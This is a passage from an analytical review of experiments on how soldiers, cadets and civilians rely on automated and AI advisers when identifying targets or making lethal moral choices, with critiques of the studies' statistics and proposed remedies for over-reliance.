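|---|---|---|
| Drone task, students | about 30% | 58% |
| Drone task, adults online | about 35% | 67% |
| Aircraft task, public in nine countries | 23% | at most about 46% |
| Aircraft task, matched young public | 23% (or 11.6%) | at most about 46% (or 23%) |
| Aircraft task, West Point cadets | 14% (or 6.5%) | at most about 28% (or 13%) |

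The rates in brackets are the lower ones from the discussion of the cadet results. If the higher rates are correct, the public followed the advice in just under half of disagreements over aircraft, well below the Merced rates but of the same order of magnitude. The cadets followed it much less often by either set of figures.

The chance to check an answer probably explains part of the remaining gap. Participants who doubted their identification of an aircraft could compare it with the guide, while those in the drone task had to rely on their memory of a symbol that had vanished. When a hidden feature made checking impossible, the public's switching rose by about four percentage points, or roughly eight points as a share of disagreements. That would mean a switching rate of up to about 50% in the harder rounds, not far below the Merced students' 58%. The public's poor practice scores suggest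 that many people didn't use the guide well even when it was sufficient, so the rise may understate how much checking helps those who can do it.

Participants in the aircraft task also had no robot talking to them, but this probably made little difference, since participants in Merced still changed 65% of the identifications that were contradicted by a machine showing only a text box. People's beliefs about the adviser may have mattered more. The Merced robot said that it was programmed for its task, and people expect computers to excel at that kind of task. The aircraft adviser had no such obvious advantage, and in half of the advised rounds participants read that it was unfinished.

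Feedback may have helped too. Before receiving any advice, participants in the aircraft task learned five times whether they had been right, while the Merced participants never received such feedback. A cadet who had already given four or five correct answers had some basis for trusting her own judgment over a stranger's, which students in the drone task lacked. Researchers could test how much this matters by giving cadets the drone task, or by giving Merced's participants a few practice rounds with feedback first, but nobody appears to have tried either.

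## Experiments with imperfect aids and ways to make people check them

The robot in the drone task and the adviser in the aircraft task were right only half the time, so neither was worth listening to. Engineers design real aids to be more accurate. A soldier whose aid is right 80% or 90% of the time benefits from following most of its advice, but unless she checks it, she will eventually make an error by following it. Researchers studied this problem well before the current interest in AI, using equipment meant to keep infantry from shooting their own side.

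### Devices that recognize friends

With an older kind of combat identification aid, the soldier aims at a figure and sends out a microwave or laser signal. If the figure is wearing a working transponder, the transponder sends a reply and the aid marks the figure as a friend. Without a reply, the aid can report only "unknown", because enemies and civilians don't wear the army's transponders, as Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* explains.

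The chance that an "unknown" figure is an enemy depends on who is nearby. If half of the figures in front of a patrol are friends and half are enemies, and the aid fails to get a reply from one friend in five, then 60 out of 100 figures will come up as unknown, and 50 of those (83%) will be enemies. If the patrol then moves to a village where half of the figures are still friends but the rest are split evenly between enemies and civilians, 60 out of 100 will still come up as unknown, but only 25 of those (42%) will be enemies. The aid works as well as before, but a soldier who had learned to treat "unknown" as "enemy" would now be wrong more often than right.

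*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001) reports a laboratory study of 91 students, who worked with or without an automated aid that was correct about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Misuse, which means relying on an aid too much, was more common than disuse, which means relying on it too little. The study found this over-reliance two decades before the Merced experiments, and with aids that were right more often than not.

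Imperfect aids can still be worth having. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, tested a question-and-answer aid and a system that tracks the positions of friendly troops. In a simulated task, participants who had to decide whether to shoot did better overall with either aid than with none, and equally well with both.

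In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition from real rifles at friendly and enemy targets while wearing goggles that let through varying amounts of light. The identification aid on their rifles was 100% or 60% reliable. Its reliability strongly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot, and the size of this effect depended on how well they could see. Reliability had no detectable effect on how many enemy targets they missed, though a study of twelve people could easily fail to detect a modest effect. Although the aid added a step before firing, it did not meaningfully slow the soldiers down.

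### Better judgment or a lower threshold

An aid can make people more or less willing to call something a target without making them better at telling targets from other things. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such decisions, measures sensitivity and the criterion separately. Sensitivity is how well a person distinguishes targets from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence the person requires before calling something a target.

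An analyst might mark 70% of the real targets in a set of images and 20% of the harmless objects. If she then required less evidence, she might mark 85% of the targets but, under the theory's usual assumptions, also about 37% of the harmless objects. Anyone who counted only the targets found would think she had improved, although her sensitivity would be unchanged.

Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) tested 12 expert analysts of radar images, who worked with software that marked possible targets. When the software was more reliable, the analysts found more real targets but also raised more false alarms. Reliability seemed to affect their criterion (how readily they reported a target) but not their sensitivity (how well they distinguished targets from non-targets). This is discouraging because more reliable markings contain more information, and analysts who combined them well with their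 own reading of the image should have become more sensitive. Experience alone evidently had not taught these experts to do this.

Changing the criterion for shooting can also be the right response to an aid, if the user knows how reliable the aid is. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested this with 24 people in a simulated shooting task. The participants worked both without an aid and with aids of differing reliability, and the researchers told half of them how reliable each aid was. As the reliability changed, those who were told adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than those who had to work it out from experience.

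### Aids that mark some people more often than others

More recent aids do not need transponders, because software analyses a camera image and marks anything it recognizes as a target, either in a rifle sight or in a soldier's display. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, 28 soldiers detected and identified simulated people in a virtual environment, with and without such software. The software was more likely to detect one kind of target than the other. It did not label anyone as friend or enemy, but soldiers who knew of this tendency could use it as a clue to a target's identity.

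Suppose that the software puts a box around 90% of friends and 60% of enemies, and that the two are equally common. A person with a box has a 60% chance of being a friend (0.9 / 1.5), and a person without one has a 20% chance (0.1 / 0.5). The absence of a box is the stronger clue, and it points towards shooting, although some people without a box are friends. A soldier can't use this clue if she doesn't know about the software's tendency, and she will be misled if her superiors have told her wrongly which kind of target it favours.

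Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Justin Hollands of the Canadian military's research agency studied how soldiers use automated systems that help them identify targets. According to Motherboard, they told participants how reliable the system was, usually between 50% and 100%, and how likely it was to detect a soldier compared with a civilian. Participants then saw the system's yellow boxes in the sight of a modified rifle. Hollands said that participants who knew of the system's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with that bias. They also detected targets much better with the system than without it, whichever way it was biased.

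Motherboard concludes that the system helped soldiers to shoot better, especially when they knew how much to trust it. Hollands's remarks support only the narrower claim that participants used what they had heard about the system. Identifying more targets in line with its bias makes a soldier more accurate only if she doesn't give the clue too much weight. Jamieson argued that an aid need not be perfect, or even as good as a soldier, as long as a human pulls the trigger and understands the aid's weaknesses. He also argued that designers should put more effort into communicating reliability. Understanding an aid's weaknesses is difficult in practice because, as Jamieson said, developers are unwilling to reveal how reliable their systems are, since the information is sensitive.

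### Trust that follows results

People who don't know how reliable an aid is may still learn it by watching how its advice turns out. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) used data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' images. They could see only one of the two tasks at a time, so checking an image meant neglecting the steering. An automatic detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable warned them of possible threats. Each person completed 100 trials, rated their trust after each one, and could earn a bonus of up to $5 for doing well.

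Guo and Yang describe trust with two running totals, α for evidence in the detector's favour and β for evidence against it. Trust is the share that is favourable:

trust = α / (α + β).

Each success adds a fixed amount *w*ₛ to α, and each failure adds *w*f to β. For most participants, *w*f was larger than *w*ₛ, so a failure generally counted for more than a success. If the detector's reliability is *r*, trust eventually settles at

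*r w*ₛ / [*r w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) *w*f].

To illustrate the model, Guo and Yang set *w*ₛ to 20 and *w*f to 50. With those values, trust settles well below the detector's reliability:

| Detector's reliability | Trust in the long run |
|---|---|
| 90% | 78% |
| 80% | 62% |
| 70% | 48% |

The gap suggests that people who can see an aid's mistakes may end up trusting it too little. By contrast, the Merced participants, who saw none of the robot's mistakes, rated it as better than themselves. But a trust rating is not an estimate of probability, so the gap does not prove that people would follow the detector too rarely.

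The model also implies that early failures lower trust far more than late ones. Suppose a person begins with α = 60 and β = 20, so her trust is 75%. If the first trial is a failure, her trust drops to 46%. If she instead completes 100 trials with an 80% reliable detector, her trust is about 62%, and one more failure lowers it by only a point. This small change is reasonable as long as the detector stays the same.

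Suppose the aid then drops to being right only half the time, perhaps because the enemy has learned to disguise its vehicles. After 20 more trials her trust would still be about 55%, although in the long run it should settle at 29%. Guo and Yang assume constant reliability and name this as a limitation. It would be a serious one in war, because an opponent has a strong reason to make an aid fail once its users trust it.

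Not all participants behaved as the model predicts. Most adjusted their trust in response to results until it settled. Others, whom Guo and Yang call oscillators, had trust that kept fluctuating, and a few "disbelievers" reported very low trust almost throughout. Four people reported trust close to zero for most of the experiment. Even with the same evidence, these people would presumably need different kinds of help, and a warning against trusting machines too much would not help the disbelievers.

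### Misses and false alarms

The model treats all failures alike, but a detector can either miss a threat or report one that isn't there, and a single reliability figure doesn't show how often each happens. For example, a detector might be right about 80% of threats and 80% of harmless images, in an area where one image in five contains a threat. Out of 100 images, it would correctly report 16 of the 20 threats and wrongly report 16 of the 80 harmless images, so its warnings would be right only half the time. When it gave no warning, it would be right 64 times out of 68, or 94%.

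An operator of this detector should check every warning but can worry much less when there is none. If she hears only that it is "80% reliable", she will probably trust its warnings too much. In principle, false alarms should make her slower to act on warnings, and misses should make her less willing to relax when there is no warning. Some experiments have found this pattern. In others, false alarms had both effects, apparently because people lost faith in the whole system, while misses only made them less confident when there was no warning.

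In targeting, a false alarm is a civilian marked as an enemy, and a miss is an enemy left unmarked. An armed force that tunes its software to miss few enemies will get more false alarms. It then relies on its operators to reject the false ones, and in response the operators may ignore correct warnings too.

### A robot with different priorities

Feedback is harder to learn from when the advice depends on values as well as facts. At the University of Michigan, 54 students played a soldier searching a town for gunmen, with 40 buildings in each mission. Before each search, a drone reported the chance that a gunman was inside. A software adviser with some extra information recommended going straight in or sending for an armoured robot. Sending for the robot took about 15 seconds. Without it, the soldier lost five health points if a gunman was there. After each building, participants saw what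 was inside and rated their trust in the adviser.

Bhat and Shi (2023) compared three versions of the adviser in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*. The first assumed that the participant shared its priorities between health and time. The second learned the participant's priorities from their choices but still based its recommendations on its own. The third learned the participant's priorities and adopted them. Each participant completed one mission with each version.

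In the first experiment, with 30 students, the adviser began with a good estimate of what people like them wanted, which was mostly to protect health. Participants took the recommended action in about 35 or 36 buildings out of 40, whichever version they had. The second experiment had 24 students and an adviser that started without such an estimate:

| Second experiment | Assumed shared priorities | Learned but kept its own | Adopted the participant's |
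|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended action taken, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Trust at the end of the mission, out of 100 | 33 | 35 | 64 |
| Performance score | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Participants trusted the adviser much more, and agreed with it more often, when it adopted their priorities. The differences in performance were not statistically significant, although 24 people are too few to rule out a real gain. The table also shows that participants who rated their trust at only 33 still took the recommended action 70% of the time, probably in part because the drone's report had led them to the same conclusion.

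Rejecting this adviser's recommendation is not necessarily a mistake. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, also ran a simulation in which meeting a gunman unprotected and sending for the armoured robot each carried a 10-point penalty before weighting. A person who gives health a weight of *h* and time a weight of 1 − *h*, and considers only the current building, should send for the robot when the chance of a gunman exceeds (1 − *h*) / *h*. This threshold is 25% when *h* is 0.8 and 67% when *h* is 0.6. If the adviser uses one of these weights and the human uses the other, they will disagree about every building where the chance of a gunman is between 25% and 67%, even if both use the exact odds. In the simulation, such mismatches reduced trust mainly when gunmen were common.

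Judging advice by its results also led to low trust in the simulation when the simulated human and the adviser were both extremely cautious, even though they wanted the same things. The adviser recommended protection based on the risk, but the simulated human judged each recommendation by the outcome. If the chance of a gunman is 30%, sending for the robot will look like a waste of time in seven buildings out of ten. Bhat and colleagues built this way of judging into their simulated human, so the result follows from their assumption, but real people often judge decisions by their outcomes too.

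Software that recommended holding fire whenever there was a 10% chance that civilians were present would have the same problem. It would seem too cautious nine times out of ten, and operators who judged it only by outcomes would learn to override it.

### The suspect whom nobody else chose

People who never see outcomes have only their beliefs about AI to go on. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, Klichowski (2020) studied these beliefs by asking 1,500 people to decide whom the police should kill. Participants were told about an invented smartphone function that recognizes a stranger's face and shows how many Facebook friends the person has and when they last posted. They then imagined a police officer in a room with six people, one of them a terrorist who will kill everyone within a minute. The officer scans all six faces and must choose whom to "eliminate".

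Four of the six stood out for having many or few friends, or for posting often or rarely. The other two, C and F, were average in both respects. A randomly chosen half of the participants saw only the scan results, and almost none of them picked C or F. The most common choice in this group was E, who posted often, chosen by 34%. The other half also learned that an AI had identified C as the terrorist. In this group, C was the most common choice at 35%, and 24% chose E.

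The researcher assigned people to the groups at random, so the AI's verdict almost certainly caused the difference. Unlike the Merced participants, these participants heard the verdict before answering. The 35% rate is lower than the Merced reversal rates, but the tasks differ too much for the comparison to show whether hearing advice first helps people resist it. These participants chose among six suspects, and no robot asked them to reconsider.

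Klichowski is too harsh in calling the AI's choice absurd and saying that those who agreed followed it blindly. The number of a person's Facebook friends is not evidence of whether he is a terrorist, so on the evidence given C was no less likely than E to be guilty. A random pick would be right one time in six, so anyone who believed that the AI could do even slightly better had a reason to choose C, and many believed that it could do much better. Those who chose C explained that artificial intelligence does not make mistakes, or that it has access to practically everything on the internet. As in the drone task, their choice was reasonable enough given what they believed about the AI, but nobody had given them a good reason to believe it.

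Participants explained their choices after making them, so some of the explanations may have been rationalizations. The scenario also gave them no way to spare all six suspects, so it tests whom people would kill on an AI's advice, not whether that advice would lead them to kill if they could spare everyone.

A second version used a humanoid robot and 55 participants aged 19 to 22, nearly all women. They first watched a presentation about Sophia, a well-known humanoid robot. Then they saw a similar-looking robot receive a police badge and a replica pistol, consider the six suspects for about ten seconds, and say it would shoot C. More than 85% agreed with it. When the researchers later told them that the choice made no sense, they replied that the robot must have known something humans could not know.

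The jump from 35% to 85% does not measure the effect of a robot's body, because the participants were different, the presentation had just advertised what such robots can do, and the questionnaire asked participants whether they agreed with the robot before asking for an alternative. No comparison group made the choice without the robot. Klichowski acknowledges the poor balance of men and women and the lack of replication, and notes that the experiments did not compare the AI with other sources of advice, such as an expert or a random person. Some participants might have followed anyone who claimed to know the answer.

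### What a remedy has to achieve

A remedy that only makes people less willing to change their answers will improve accuracy with a bad aid but reduce it with a good one. When the robot disagreed, the Merced students gave up about 53% of their right answers and about 72% of their wrong ones. If a warning about AI halved both rates, their accuracy over all trials would rise from 63% to 68% with the random robot, but fall from 86% to 79% with an adviser that was right 90% of the time.

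Now suppose instead that a remedy halved only the share of right answers that they gave up. Their accuracy would rise to 73% with the random robot and to 88% with the good adviser. The second kind of remedy helps people to tell good advice from bad, and is worth having with any aid. It is also harder to produce. The remedies that researchers have proposed differ in how directly anyone has tried them on targets:

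| Remedy | Tests on identifying targets | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answer before seeing the advice | Part of the drone and aircraft tasks, but not compared with seeing the advice first | Time for an unaided look |
| Wait, or ask for the advice | Apparently none; tested on planning meals | Delay, and good advice that nobody requests |
| Explanations | Little direct evidence; tested on evacuation and other tasks | Reading time, and bad advice made more convincing |
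| Information about reliability | Several experiments with identification aids | Little time, but harm if the figure is wrong |
| Practice with feedback | Part of the aircraft task; results shown throughout the surveillance task | Training time, and targets whose identity is known |

### Thinking before following

Cognitive forcing procedures interrupt a person's quick acceptance of advice and make her think. The best-known test, which Holbrook and colleagues cite in support of such measures, is in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. In this experiment, 199 people had to replace an ingredient in a meal to make it healthier, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw the advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these three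 procedures with simply showing the advice and an explanation, and with no AI.

The three procedures reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and on average the benefits were greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. In armed forces, operators may look for ways round a procedure they dislike, and those less inclined to think hard, who most need the help, would benefit least.

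Having people answer before they get the advice does not by itself prevent heavy over-reliance. The Merced participants all gave their own answer before the robot spoke, but they still deferred to it in most disagreements.

The difference between the two tasks suggests that more thinking helps when people can still examine the evidence. A person planning a meal can look at the ingredients again, whereas a Merced participant had only a fading memory to reason from. An operator with a live video feed, a map and a colleague to call is in a better position than one with a single blurred image. A compulsory pause is most useful when the operator can use it to look for evidence that the machine did not supply.

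How much delay is acceptable depends on the decision. Thirty seconds matters little in a strike planned over several days but is far too long for a crew with a missile approaching. Giving advice only on request saves time when an operator feels sure, but it fails when she is confident and wrong, because she has no reason to ask and a correct warning about a civilian could go unread. Having her answer before she sees the advice takes as long as she needs to look properly. Even if this doesn't change her final decision, it leaves a record of when she disagreed with the system and whether she then changed her answer. An armed force could use such records to find out whether its operators were still making their own judgments.

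### Explanations, displays and practice

The effect of explaining a system's advice depends on whether the explanation contains evidence that people can verify. The robot in the virtual evacuations regained followers by claiming, without evidence, to know the closest exit. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. They favour designs that get users to verify the advice. For a targeting aid, that would mean showing the operator which part of the image led to the label "weapon", so that she could see that it was a shovel.

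Of the remedies, telling people how reliable an aid is has the most direct support from target identification experiments. Participants in the combat identification experiments used the information, and giving it takes almost no time. However, people who know that an aid is good follow it more, which is correct on average but makes the remaining errors harder to catch. The reliability figure must also apply to the place where soldiers use the aid, and it must come from real results, since the words "extensive testing" alone swayed the cadets in the aircraft task.

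Gardony and colleagues, who study displays that mark possible targets in a soldier's view, recommend frequencies such as "1 out of 10" over percentages because people understand them better, particularly people who are less comfortable with numbers. In their virtual reality experiment, people were cautious about calling a target an enemy when it was easy to make out. They were less cautious with distant targets, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of greater trust in the aid. If so, people relied on the aid more when its advice was harder to check. A display could therefore show how reliable the aid is at the target's distance, since a camera may also capture less detail at long range.

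Practice with feedback helps more than any label because it teaches people how accurate they are as well as how accurate the aid is, and they need to know both to decide whether to defer to it. The surveillance experiment shows that people adjust to results, although they tend to weigh failures more heavily than successes. Training could correct for this by showing them a long run of cases with the totals, including rare errors. An aid that errs on average once in 200 cases has a 61% chance of making no mistakes in 100, so an operator could finish a course of that length without seeing it fail.

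Instructors can arrange for such failures in a simulator, where they know who every target is. After a real strike, often nobody knows who the target was, so operators, like the Merced participants, get no feedback on whether they were right. They therefore have to practise before deployment, and again whenever the software or the enemy's behaviour changes.

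## A three-month field study of cadets with a robot adviser

In most of these experiments, participants met their adviser on the day they had to decide whether to follow its advice, but an operator may work with the same system for months, long enough to learn its faults or to stop looking for them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) tested 62 US military cadets who had worked with either a robot or a human adviser for three months. The test was a moral dilemma about whose lives to sacrifice, so the study shows how advice affects people's values rather than their ability to identify targets.

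### Three months of work and one dilemma

The cadets, whose average age was 19, were taking a course in military strategy that included exercises in a realistic command centre. The researchers randomly assigned 41 of them to work with a Furhat, a robot head with an animated face, and 21 to work with a human. Both kinds of adviser gathered intelligence, validated targets and analysed threats. Tossell and colleagues report no results from this part of the work, so the study does not show whether cadets checked the targets the robot had validated.

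After a final simulation, each cadet read about a war between unnamed countries and chose one of five options:

| Option | Who dies | Approximate total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All soldiers, no civilians | 6 million |
| 2 | Most soldiers, few civilians | 6 million |
| 3 | A balance of soldiers and civilians | 5 million |
| 4 | Few soldiers, most civilians | 5 million |
| 5 | No soldiers, all civilians | 4 million |

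Each cadet then read their adviser's recommendation to minimize total deaths, which meant option 5. They chose again and explained their choice. The same adviser then recommended minimizing civilian deaths, which meant option 1, and the cadets made and explained a third choice.

### How far the advice moved them

About half of the cadets changed their answer after the advice to minimize total deaths, and nearly all of those changed it again after the opposite advice.

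| | Human adviser (21) | Robot adviser (41) | All (62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed after advice to minimize total deaths | 10 (47.6%) | 20 (48.8%) | 30 (48.4%) |
| Of those, changed again after advice to minimize civilian deaths | 10 (100%) | 18 (90%) | 28 (93.3%) |

The median answer moved from option 2 to option 3 and then back to option 2. Option 3 is a natural stopping point because it leads to as many deaths as option 4 but fewer civilian deaths. One cadet settled for the next best option because killing only civilians "would make me a monster".

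Cadets who started at option 5 could not move closer to the first recommendation. Tossell and colleagues say that 39% of first answers were at one extreme or the other, split almost evenly, which would put about a dozen cadets at option 5. The 30 who changed would then be 60% of those who could move closer. But the published averages are slightly too low for an even split, so the true share was probably between 48% and 60%.

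Of the 30 cadets who changed their answers after the first recommendation, which was to minimize total deaths, 16 (53%) ended with the answer they had started with. Tossell and colleagues describe the other 14 as having integrated the new advice, with lasting changes to their moral stance. But the published totals suggest that only one of the 14 kept any of the shift towards minimizing total deaths, and that the other 13 ended up further from that recommendation than they began. After the later advice about civilians, 34 cadets changed their answers, all towards fewer civilian deaths. Of these, 28 had also changed after the first recommendation, so the other six had resisted it. By the end, 19 cadets had moved towards sparing civilians compared with their first answer, and only one had moved the other way. The 19 include the six who had resisted the first recommendation, so the remaining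 13 must be among the 14.

The totals also show that not every change followed the robot's advice. Two cadets with the robot changed their answer once and then kept the new one. If both had followed the robot, two cadets would have finished closer to option 5, but only one did. At least one therefore moved away from the robot's advice, so the robot persuaded at most 19 of its 41 cadets (46%).

### Why a change of answer is not an error here

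The cadets' dilemma has no factually correct answer, unlike the drone task of Holbrook and colleagues, in which a participant who reversed an identification became either right or wrong about who was in the building. Someone who wants as few deaths as possible will choose option 5, and someone who thinks soldiers should bear the risks of war will choose option 1, without either of them misreading the situation. Automation bias and algorithm aversion therefore cannot be measured here as the aircraft researchers count them, and a rate of 48% is neither too high nor too low in itself. The law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, so it may rule out some options, but the study did not score answers by their legality.

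When the adviser reversed itself, 28 of 30 cadets changed their minds again. This suggests that many were responding to whichever consideration they had read last, or were glad of a reason to return to their own view. A person may have good reason to change her mind on a moral question if an adviser reminds her of something she had overlooked, or if she respects the adviser's judgment. But the recommendations gave the cadets no new facts, because the options already listed the death tolls, and a cadet who had changed out of respect for the adviser should have respected its judgment less after the reversal.

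Advice about values can affect a decision to fire even when everyone agrees on what the target is. If an adviser persuades an operator that a wrongful strike is only three times as bad as a missed enemy, rather than nine times, the certainty she needs before firing drops from 90% to 75%. She will then fire on some targets she would have spared, though her estimates of who they are have not changed. A test of her identification accuracy would not detect this influence.

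Tossell and colleagues call the return towards sparing civilians a "moral rebound" and suggest that it protects people, who reassert their own values after an AI has swayed them. However, the cadets reasserted theirs only after the adviser had argued for the other side. If they had had to decide after the first recommendation, there would have been no rebound. The researchers' untested proposal that systems present competing values together is therefore more reassuring than the rebound itself.

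### The cadets' explanations

Two raters sorted the cadets' written explanations by theme. An explanation could contain several themes.

| Cadets who mentioned | Human adviser: after first / second advice | Robot adviser: after first / second advice |
|---|---|---|
| Minimizing total deaths | 9 / 8 | 20 / 9 |
| Protecting civilians | 6 / 11 | 14 / 24 |
| Trust or distrust of the adviser | 3 / 2 | 8 / 4 |
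| Soldiers' duty to bear the risk | 3 / 6 | 6 / 12 |

Several cadets denied that the robot had any moral authority. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote, and another thought it useful for intelligence but not for advice. No cadet with a human adviser questioned the adviser's basic capacity for moral reasoning, although one called him an idiot. Yet the two groups changed their answers equally often. Few cadets in either group said they had simply done what the adviser asked.

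The cadets who wrote these remarks may not be the ones who changed their answers, so the remarks do not establish that people follow a machine whose moral authority they reject. At least one cadet who distrusted the robot's morals kept his answer after its first recommendation. To test the idea, the researchers would have to compare how often sceptical and trusting cadets changed their answers. The cadets' explanations are also weak evidence of what caused a change, because they wrote them afterwards, when the recommendation had just given them a respectable reason.

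Comparisons between the two groups' reasons are also unreliable. Tossell and colleagues note beneath their table of themes that every cadet with a human adviser gave an explanation both times, for a total of 42, but cadets with the robot gave only 59 of a possible 82. They still calculated the robot group's percentages out of all 41 cadets.

They also report that mentions of trust fell significantly after the second recommendation, and interpret this as less dependence on the adviser. But the category includes expressions of distrust, so fewer mentions need not mean less trust. The reported result is also impossible given the published counts. Mentions fell from 11 to 6. They report a test value of 7.11, but with a net fall of five, the test they used can give at most 3.2, which is not significant. Their values for total deaths and civilian protection are also higher than the counts allow,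 though those two changes could still be significant.

### How well the study separates robot from human

Tossell and colleagues conclude that robots can influence moral decisions as effectively as humans, but their study is too small to establish this. The observed rates differ by only about one percentage point. However, with 41 cadets in one group and 21 in the other, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 25 points in the human's favour to about 27 in the robot's.

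The right way to test that claim is with an equivalence test. The researcher chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. Tossell and colleagues set this limit at 0.75 points on the five-point scale and say that they ran such tests, but their article does not give the results. They describe 0.75 as a quarter of the scale's range, but a scale from 1 to 5 spans four points, so 0.75 is 19% of the range. The limit is also generous, since the advice moved the median by only one point. Judging by the spread of answers after the first recommendation, groups of this size could pass the test only if their averages were within about a tenth of a point of each other.

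Other evidence makes it plausible that AI and human advice have roughly equal influence. In the West Point aircraft survey by Kahn and colleagues, cadets changed their answers about as often for an AI as for a human analyst. In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff found that AI and human advice had comparable influence across nine moral dilemmas, and again in a study of everyday moral decisions.

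Both groups of cadets read the same advice as text, so the robot's face and voice played no part when they decided. The cadets had to rely on memory for who their adviser was, and at least one had forgotten who the human adviser was. The robot and the human may have had equal influence only because cadets responded to the words and paid little attention to who had sent them. A robot that argued its case aloud might have more or less influence, although a robot's appearance made little difference in the drone experiments.

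The effect of three months of familiarity is also unclear, as Tossell and colleagues acknowledge. No group received the advice from an adviser they had just met, and nobody faced a similar dilemma at the start of the course. The results suggest that a robot's advice can still influence cadets who have known it for three months, but they may have been more or less susceptible to it on the first day.

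### Repeated questions and a fixed order

Unlike the drone task, the cadets' study did not measure how often people change an answer merely because someone asks again. A group that answered three times without advice would have provided that measure.

The direction of the changes is good evidence that the advice influenced the cadets' answers. After the recommendation to minimize total deaths, nearly all changes were towards more civilian deaths, and after the opposite recommendation, every change was towards fewer. Random changes would have gone in both directions each time, and a general tendency to become more protective of civilians would not explain the first shift. But cadets may also have treated each recommendation as a hint about what their instructors wanted. One cadet wrote of adjusting an answer to follow the adviser's "request".

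The effect of the second recommendation is harder to isolate, because many cadets might have returned to their original answers without it. The 19 who ended up more protective of civilians than they began are better evidence, since they went past their original answers. If cadets had been equally likely to end up on either side of their first answers, a split as lopsided as 19 to one would occur less than once in 20,000 studies. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but cadets may have become more reluctant to kill civilians simply because they were asked about it three times.

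Every cadet received the recommendations in the same order, so the study cannot separate the effect of the advice's content from the effect of its order. People may be more easily persuaded to protect civilians, or they may follow whatever advice they heard last. Giving half of the cadets the civilian advice first would distinguish these explanations. If people follow the latest advice, those cadets would finish closer to option 5.

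Wolff's dilemmas suggest that the effect of advice depends on its content. Advice to respect a moral rule reliably increased choices that did so, whereas advice to maximize the overall benefit had little effect. In the cadets' study, advice to maximize the benefit did influence choices, perhaps because option 3 let people save a million lives without abandoning civilians altogether.

### Belgian experiments on decisions to attack

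Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, gave 31 cadets at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels decisions closer to those of a drone operator. A simulated radar display showed friendly troops and sometimes an enemy. If a cadet did not attack, the enemy would kill five friendly soldiers. In the difficult trials, attacking put 10, 20 or 30 nearby friendly soldiers at risk, with a 10% to 50% chance of death depending on their distance from the enemy. The team later published the work in *Acta Psychologica*, according to Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026), in *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*.

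Unlike the choice between soldiers and civilians, this task has a correct answer for anyone who wants to lose as few friendly troops as possible. If attacking puts twenty soldiers at 40% risk, the expected loss is eight deaths, so the cadet should hold fire and accept five deaths. With ten soldiers at the same risk, the expected loss is four, so she should attack. Cadets used a basic display, a display with an added scale showing the risk, or a system that recommended the option with the smaller expected loss.

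| Assistance | Choices with the smallest expected loss | Felt responsibility (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic display | 94.1% | 84.1 |
| Risk scale | 92.6% | 71.7 |
| Recommendation | 95.8% | 58.6 |

The system did not significantly change how often cadets attacked, but this comparison was very unlikely to reveal any influence it had. Of the 15 difficult combinations of numbers and risks, seven favoured attacking, seven favoured holding fire and one was a tie. A cadet who followed every recommendation would therefore have attacked about half the time, close to the cadets' average of 54% across all three levels of assistance.

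The share of choices with the smallest expected loss is a better measure. Salatino and colleagues conclude from it that the recommendations significantly changed moral choices. However, cadets who received a recommendation did significantly better than those who had the risk scale, but not significantly better than those who had the basic display. Most of the trials were also easy, which left little room for improvement. Because the recommendations always favoured the smaller expected loss, the experiment could not show whether cadets would notice a bad recommendation.

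Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, then tested whether haste increases reliance on AI. They gave 36 cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds to decide on a drone attack, with and without AI advice. Participants attacked in 96% of trials where an attack was clearly justified, 2% where it was clearly wrong and 60% where the choice was morally difficult. The researchers report that neither the AI nor the time limit affected these rates. Participants felt slightly less responsible under the shorter limit (70.8 compared with 73.3), which the researchers take as support for the idea that haste may lead to over-reliance. However, they do not report how often participants agreed with the AI, so the lower ratings do not show that participants followed its advice more often.

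### Wrong advice to soldiers

Two other experiments found that AI advice did change military participants' decisions about force. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, an aggressive or a conservative AI influenced cadets' decisions in morally difficult situations. In the preprint *Split-Second Decisions*, cadets and officers decided whether to bomb a position with advice from an AI that was sometimes obviously wrong. AI assistance made them more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations. Time pressure did not strengthen this effect, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

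This is the most direct evidence that military training does not fully protect people from bad advice about using force. The cadets who chose between soldiers and civilians could not be wrong in this sense, and the West Point cadets identified aircraft without firing. The finding on time pressure suggests that giving operators a few more seconds would not be enough to make them reject bad recommendations.

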